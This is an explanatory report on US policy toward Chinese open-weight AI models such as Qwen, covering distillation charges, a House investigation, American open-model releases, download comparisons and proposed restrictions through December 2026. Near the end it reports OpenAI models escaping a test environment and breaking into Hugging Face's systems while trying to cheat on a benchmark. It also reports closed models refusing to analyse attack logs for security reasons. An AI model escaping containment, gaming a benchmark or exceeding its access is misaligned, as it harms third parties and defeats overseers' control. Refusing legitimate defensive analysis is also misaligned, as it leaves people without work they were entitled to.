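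American companies and officials also object to how Alibaba built its recent models. In June 2026 Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models and a direct competitor of Alibaba, told US senators that Alibaba's Qwen lab had used 25,000 fake accounts to hold nearly 29 million exchanges with Claude between April and June (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude*).

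In a joint advisory on 8 September, three US security agencies (the NSA, the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA) also accused six Chinese developers, including Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models. The agencies judged that the Chinese government was probably aware of it.

Distillation is a common technique, and DeepSeek used it openly for its small R1 models. It is not itself illegal, but Anthropic and OpenAI forbid customers to use their models' answers to build competing products, and the charge against Alibaba also involves fake accounts. How much distillation helped Alibaba is less clear. The House Homeland Security Committee and the China committee attribute much of Chinese developers' apparent progress to capabilities taken from American models, but their claim is about the group as a whole rather than Qwen in particular. American firms also openly sell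 Chinese labs training data, worth about $500 million a year according to a Forbes estimate cited in the House report.

This matters to Qwen's users mainly because of future versions. If much of Qwen's progress came from Claude's answers, better policing of accounts in the United States could delay improvements, whatever Alibaba decided about licences. The models users already have would be unaffected.

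### The House investigation and the comparison with Huawei

Two committees of the US House of Representatives began investigating Chinese models on 29 April 2026. The House Homeland Security Committee's *Chairmen Garbarino, Moolenaar Announce Joint Investigation into National Security Risks* (2026) lists Alibaba among the developers, along with DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax. The committees wrote first to Airbnb and to Anysphere, which makes the Cursor coding tool, and then, on 31 July, to the delivery company DoorDash. All three companies supplied documents and briefed committee staff.

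*US lawmakers’ request for information from DoorDash on use of Chinese AI* (2026), published by the state-run Global Times, quoted Chinese experts who called the inquiry politically driven and said it would raise costs for American companies and consumers. The chairmen had acknowledged in their letter to DoorDash that Chinese models could offer lower costs and greater customisation, according to the House Select Committee on China's *House Committees Investigate DoorDash’s Use of Chinese AI* (2026).

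The committees published their 50-page report on 20 November. In the foreword, the chairmen compare Chinese models to telephone network equipment from the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE. A House committee warned about that equipment in 2012, but small and rural carriers kept buying it because it was cheap and worked. Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to remove it. The chairmen think models could be harder to remove, because anyone can download one, adapt it, rename it and put it inside another product. For example, Anysphere built its Composer 2 model on one from Moonshot AI, and the public learned this only after an outside developer identified the Moonshot model.

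The report also describes the spread of Chinese models as a deliberate strategy. It quotes researchers at a Chinese state academy who describe combining cheap exports with "high-stickiness ecosystem binding", and says that the "monetization phase has begun". The Qwen3.8-Max licence fits that description, but it is equally consistent with a cloud company wanting payment from firms that resell its work. Zhou's hope that Chinese models would help shape technical standards is closer to what worries the chairmen, since a supplier can gain such influence without being paid.

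The report also cites Chinese procurement records that show the army ordering systems that run DeepSeek and other Chinese models, and the committees point out that major American companies use some of the same model families. This overlap is little evidence of risk to those companies, because an army can download a free model as easily as a travel company can, and its choice doesn't change how the model behaves on someone else's server.

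The comparison with Huawei is weaker on removal, because engineers had to replace network equipment at each site, whereas a company can often replace a model by changing which one its software calls. The best available figures come from DoorDash, which told the committees that it had deployed 25 Chinese model families, counting only those that had each cost at least $5,000 in computing and operation. DoorDash said that replacing one model embedded in a larger system could take up to six months, but that it could stop using most of the others almost immediately.

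These are DoorDash's own estimates, and the company had a reason to play down its reliance when Congress was asking. Because the threshold was only $5,000, many of the 25 may have been minor uses. Still, the estimates suggest that the difficulty of switching depends on how much a company has built around the model. A firm that calls an unmodified Qwen through a standard interface can test a replacement in days. A firm that has trained Qwen on its own records must train another model and check the results before it can switch. Airbnb has done such training for a system that summarizes about 250,000 support cases and calls a day. A well-staffed company can plan for the expense of retraining if it knows which of its products contain a Chinese model.

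## American open models and proposed limits on Chinese ones, 2025–2026

A company can easily give up Qwen only if another model does the same job at a similar price. In mid-2025 the leading American developers mostly sold closed models, and Meta had stopped supplying a full range of open ones. Since then, Americans worried about Chinese models have tried to build more open models at home and to make Chinese ones harder to use. By December 2026 American developers had produced several good open models, while the limits on Chinese ones were still mostly proposals.

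### The AI Action Plan and the ATOM Project

The Trump administration published its AI Action Plan on 23 July 2025. A short passage calls for leading open models "founded on American values". It argues that open models could become global standards in business and research, and so have geostrategic value, but doesn't mention China. Most of the help it proposes concerns computing power. Start-ups and academics often have to sign long contracts to rent large numbers of chips, so the plan suggests a financial market in computing time. It also backs a federal programme that gives researchers access to computers. The plan lets developers decide whether to release a model, and it came with no money of its own.

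Less than two weeks later, Nathan Lambert launched the ATOM (American Truly Open Models) Project. Lambert and Brand write that a wave of very capable Chinese models that summer prompted the project. Lambert argued that researchers and start-ups build on the best open model they can get, so a country that stops supplying it loses influence over their work. He asked for at least one American lab devoted to open models, with 10,000 or more of the latest AI chips.

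The Action Plan would help many small developers rent some chips, whereas Lambert wanted thousands of chips in one place, because training a single strong model requires them to run together for weeks. Lambert had a stake in the outcome, since he then worked at the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit that trains open models and was an obvious candidate for support.

### What American developers released

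OpenAI released the gpt-oss models, its first open-weight language models since 2019, on 5 August 2025. This was the day after Lambert's appeal, too soon to be a response to it. The larger model, gpt-oss-120b, can run on one data-centre chip, and the smaller, gpt-oss-20b, on a good laptop. OpenAI funded them itself and released them under Apache 2.0, without the training data. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, told CNBC that if OpenAI hadn't released them, the world would have built mostly on Chinese open models. He said this was a factor in the decision but not the only one.

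In August 2025 the US National Science Foundation committed $75 million over five years to the Allen Institute, and Nvidia added $77 million. The grant's main stated purpose was to give scientists models they could inspect and rebuild. The comparison with China came more from commentators, including Lambert. That November the institute released OLMo 3 in sizes of 7 billion and 32 billion parameters, under Apache 2.0 and with its training data and code, so it is open source in the strict sense.

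Nvidia funds its Nemotron models from its very profitable chip business. In March 2026 it released Nemotron 3 Super, which has about 120 billion parameters, under its own licence, which allows commercial use, and published much of the training data. Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) points out that every additional model creates demand for Nvidia's chips. This gives Nvidia a simpler motive than the one in news coverage, which presented the Nemotron 3 family as an answer to Chinese models. Nvidia also benefits when customers run Qwen on its hardware.

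Reflection AI, a New York start-up founded by two former Google DeepMind researchers, is the most explicit about competing with China. In October 2025 its chief executive, Misha Laskin, called DeepSeek and Qwen a wake-up call. The company released its first model, Beam, on 5 October 2026. *Reflection AI unveils its first open model, Beam* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the company is valued at $25 billion, has Nvidia among its backers and has agreed to supply models to the US Departments of Energy and War. Reflection also signed computing contracts worth $7.3 billion in the summer of 2026, nearly fifty times the whole Allen Institute award.

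On Reflection's own tests, Beam scored about as well as GLM-5.2, which the Beijing company Z.ai (also known as Zhipu) had released in July. Z.ai had replaced that model with GLM-5.3 in August, before Beam came out. Reflection also said that Beam was three to four times as efficient as open models from other Western companies. This could matter a great deal to customers, but the comparison leaves out Qwen and DeepSeek, which a cost-conscious American company is likely to be considering.

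Thinking Machines Lab, founded by former OpenAI chief technology officer Mira Murati, released its first model in July 2026, and several Western companies released open models the week Beam launched, according to Capelouto (2026) in *The West's open-source AI race kicks into high gear*.

### How many people used them

Because small models dominate raw download totals, Lambert and Brand devised a relative adoption metric. A model's score is its downloads a set number of days after release, divided by the tenth-highest figure among leading models of similar size at the same age. A score of 1 means the model matches the tenth-ranked one.

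Two American models did very well by this measure. Gpt-oss-120b scored 19 after a week and 20 after six months. Nemotron 3 Super scored 17 after a week and 19 after two weeks, then fell to 11 by day 60. The Qwen3.5 model closest in size, with 122 billion parameters, scored between 5 and 7 over its first 60 days.

The scores also reflect the competition, because few developers have released a popular model between 100 billion and 250 billion parameters. By May 2026 gpt-oss-120b had 37.8 million downloads, while the runner-up in that range, an older Mistral model, had 6.1 million. Lambert and Brand take the scores as a sign of the relative popularity of American models, but the Chinese model GLM-5 also reached 20 in its own size class after 30 days. Gpt-oss-20b's result is more impressive because it had stronger rivals. It had 68.3 million downloads, compared with 37.6 million for the nearest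 Qwen model of 10 to 50 billion parameters.

The Americans did less well in total downloads. From August 2025 to March 2026, Nvidia's models had 30.7 million downloads, the Allen Institute's 14.8 million and IBM's 8.6 million. With other small American entrants, the total was about 56 million. Lambert and Brand compare this with Qwen's 942.1 million, a ratio of about 17 to 1, but Qwen's figure counts downloads since November 2023.

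A fairer comparison uses only recent downloads. Qwen added about 617 million between September 2025 and March 2026, 11 times the new American entrants' total of 56 million. That total also leaves out OpenAI, whose open models had 79 million downloads. Including them brings the American total to about 135 million, still less than a quarter of Qwen's gain.

Nemotron did better on OpenRouter. Forlini found that it ranked sixth among open models there in early October 2026, the highest of any American model. DeepSeek, Z.ai, Xiaomi and Tencent ranked above Nvidia, and gpt-oss was nineteenth.

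The new models have given American companies real alternatives to Chinese ones for some jobs, particularly where gpt-oss is the right size. But the House Homeland Security Committee and the House's China committee concluded in November 2026 that the United States had no open-weight model that was competitive at the price and performance the market demands. Independent tests help explain why more users haven't switched. On two public rankings that Lambert and Brand followed, the best Chinese open model overtook the best American one in late 2024 and was still ahead in early 2026. This lead was smaller than the Chinese lead in downloads, but developers have little reason to choose the second-best model when both are free.

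### The push for restrictions in July 2026

Some officials wanted to limit Chinese models well before 2026. *The U.S. May Not Ban Chinese AI* (2026), a summary of reporting by Axios, describes several measures the administration considered in 2025:

- The Commerce Department could add Chinese AI labs to its Entity List, which restricts exports of American goods and technology to the companies on it.
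- An executive order could make American companies that host Chinese models guarantee the models' security and accept liability for later breaches.
- Commerce could use its powers over supply-chain security against Chinese open models.
- Security agencies could publish warnings to businesses.

None of these went ahead at the time, because other officials feared the effect on innovation. Trade with China was another obstacle. In 2025, a government committee approved adding DeepSeek and more than 100 other companies to the Entity List, but the administration held off for fear of escalating tensions with Beijing, according to The Next Web's *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms*. By June 2026, the list had not been updated since the previous October, the longest gap in more than a decade, according to Malay Mail's *DeepSeek, CXMT among Chinese firms awaiting US Entity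 List action* (2026).

The argument resumed in July 2026, when Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, a cheap open model close to the best American ones. By then, several officials who had opposed restrictions had left. Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026) reported on 20 July that the administration might ban the most advanced Chinese models. Its sources also described a gentler plan, "slower and more durable" than a ban, using government purchasing rules, threats of Entity List action and publicity about security flaws.

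Purchasing rules would apply only to the government's suppliers, so a travel company with no federal contracts could ignore them. Host liability would fall on American services that run Chinese models for others, which would probably raise prices or drop the models. Neither measure would directly affect a company without federal contracts that had downloaded Qwen to its own machines.

The Entity List is also poorly suited to restricting open weights, because it mainly controls what Americans send to a listed company. For example, Zhipu was already on the list when it released a model in 2026 that NIST, the US standards institute, called the most cyber-capable open-weight model to date. Its models were also among the most used on OpenRouter that October. Listing Alibaba might deter some American customers from using Qwen, but it wouldn't remove the model files from Hugging Face.

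The security case for acting got stronger over the summer. Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict* describes national security officials alarmed by Kimi K3's strong coding ability, low cost, open weights and weak guardrails. However, a joint British and American government evaluation found the model's cyber capabilities significantly below those of other frontier models, according to Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026). In September, according to the House Homeland Security Committee, an American developer reported that Zhipu's newest open model could build complete cyber exploits about as well as Mythos Preview, an American model considered too dangerous for general release five months earlier. But attackers can download these weights from anywhere, so a rule against American companies using them would do little to prevent attacks. Such a rule makes more sense as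 protection against faults or hidden behaviour in the models.

### The open letter of 24 July

Four days after the report of a possible ban, 25 companies and organisations published an open letter defending open weights. Signatories to the original version, Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), include Microsoft, Meta, IBM, Palantir, Hugging Face and Reflection. The letter argues that open models lower costs, increase competition and let customers keep control of their data. It asks the government to give start-ups and researchers more computing power, pay for shared datasets and testing tools, and avoid "premature restrictions on open models". It also defends distillation as a normal technique, but accepts that unlawful copying of closed models is a legitimate concern.

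The letter never mentions China, though a ban on Chinese models was the obvious threat. Leaving China out let the signatories present their case as one about American leadership, but it also let them avoid the hardest question, whether American companies should use Chinese open models. Someone could agree with every argument in the letter and still want those companies to use American models instead.

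OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were not among the first signatories, and early coverage emphasised their absence. OpenAI and Google signed over the following weekend. By 3 August, more than 270 companies and organisations had signed, according to Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). Its list does not include Anthropic, but it does include DoorDash, which the House committees were investigating, and Cohere, which would publish its warning about Qwen in October.

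Axios sees the industry dividing along economic lines, and it largely is. Nvidia sells chips, Microsoft and Amazon rent out computers, and all three gain when customers run more models of any origin. Smaller signatories such as Fireworks make their money hosting open models, and a liability rule would hurt them most. OpenAI and Anthropic sell access to closed models and would gain if cheap competitors disappeared. David Sacks, an outside adviser to the White House and a longtime supporter of open models, accused the "leading closed labs" of wanting the government to eliminate their open-source competition.

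OpenAI also signed, which doesn't fit this division neatly, but it already offered open models, and the letter was general enough to commit it to very little. Anthropic didn't sign. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, stresses the common worry that a developer can't recall released weights. Anthropic's commercial interest doesn't make this wrong, and the letter concedes the point. But the argument applies equally to gpt-oss and Nemotron, so it supports limits on powerful open models in general, not special rules for Chinese ones.

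Axios suggests that an incident in July tested Amodei's argument. OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems while trying to cheat on a benchmark. This shows that capable models can be dangerous, but not that publishing weights was to blame. Hugging Face's response supports the letter's position more directly. The company tried to use commercial closed models to analyse the attack logs, but they refused on security grounds, so it used open models on its own machines instead.

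The White House moved towards the signatories' position. Officials had discussed sanctions and a ban on American cloud companies doing business with Chinese developers of open models, but after the outcry they focused on making American models more competitive, according to The Decoder's summary of a New York Times report. The administration's framework for testing powerful models before release, completed in August, states that it does not restrict open models already released. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) quotes one participant as saying limits on the use of Chinese models were "still being negotiated separately".

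### Congress and the House recommendations

On 1 September, members of Congress advanced the Open-Source AI Leadership Act, which would promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones (The Star, *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race*, 2026). Two weeks later Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, told Congress that the country needed more open-source models to compete with China (Revell, *Bessent says US needs more open-source AI models to compete with China*, 2026). But by 17 September, none of the 11 AI bills that had cleared committee over the summer had reached the House floor (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026).

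Chinese commentators saw the bill as a sign of weakness. *Geopolitics can't give US the AI open-source ecosystem it seeks* (2026), a commentary in the state-run Global Times, attributed it to "deep-seated anxiety" about China's rise in open-source AI and blamed a few Silicon Valley giants for keeping the American industry closed. The second point is close to what Lambert and Sacks say. The commentary also complained that Washington is turning technology into a geopolitical contest, but it did not mention Beijing's own aim of building an open-source ecosystem with international influence.

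The House committees' report of 20 November contains 12 recommendations, and the first group concerns building an American alternative. *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) lists others: keeping Chinese models out of federal contract work and sensitive functions in critical infrastructure, having the government test Chinese models systematically, and creating an "AI bill of materials" that lists the models inside a product.

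The bill of materials would address a problem the other measures mostly miss, which is that a company can't assess or replace a model it doesn't know it has. Anysphere's customers, for example, had no easy way to know that Composer 2 came from a Moonshot model. It would be useful for American models too, for instance if someone found a security flaw in gpt-oss. But it depends on suppliers knowing and honestly reporting where their models came from, and many derivatives on Hugging Face are themselves based on other derivatives.

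The ban on sensitive uses is easier to justify than a general ban, because a fault in a power company's software could do far more damage than one in a travel app. It would still need a definition of a Chinese model, including whether the term covers a small American Llama model that DeepSeek trained on R1's answers, or a Qwen model that an American company has heavily retrained.

Mark Montgomery of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank that favours a hard line on China, told Smalley that companies and utilities would always put cost ahead of security. DoorDash and Airbnb both run their models more carefully than that suggests, but a small utility may lack the staff to do so.

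### The disclosure plan and the position in December

Two days before the House report came out, Reuters' *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026) reported that the Treasury and the White House science office had discussed a softer option, making companies say on their websites whether they used Chinese models. The aim was to discourage use through publicity, without new restrictions that might anger industry or Beijing. Reuters could not establish whether the idea was gaining support or would become a formal rule.

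Airbnb's response gives some idea of how such a rule would work. In October 2025, its chief executive said the company relied heavily on Qwen. Asked about the plan a year later, Airbnb said the vast majority of its AI ran on American models and that it used the few Chinese ones through approved American providers, the Taiwanese outlet 商傳媒 reported in *防堵技術滲透* (2026). Both statements could be true if Airbnb changed its models or if Qwen handled a large part of one service. But the difference in tone suggests that publicity alone was already making companies less willing to praise Chinese models.

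John Moolenaar, who chairs the House's China committee, called disclosure an important step in managing the risks. The Chinese embassy said it opposed politicising trade and technology. Customers would learn little about risk from a yes or no on a website. A company that uses Qwen to summarise text on an isolated server would have to make the same declaration as one that gives it control of an internet-connected computer. A notice that also described the task and where the model ran would be more useful, though companies would object to revealing that much to competitors.

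In early December 2026, no general federal rule stopped a private American company from downloading Qwen, adapting it or selling a product built on it. The defence authorisation act of December 2025 had barred DeepSeek from the Defense Department's systems, which mattered to military suppliers but not to most companies. The disclosure rule and the House recommendations remained proposals. The strongest step officials had taken was to issue public warnings, including the September advisory that accused Alibaba and five other developers of distillation. Many American companies had no cheaper model of Qwen's quality to switch to.
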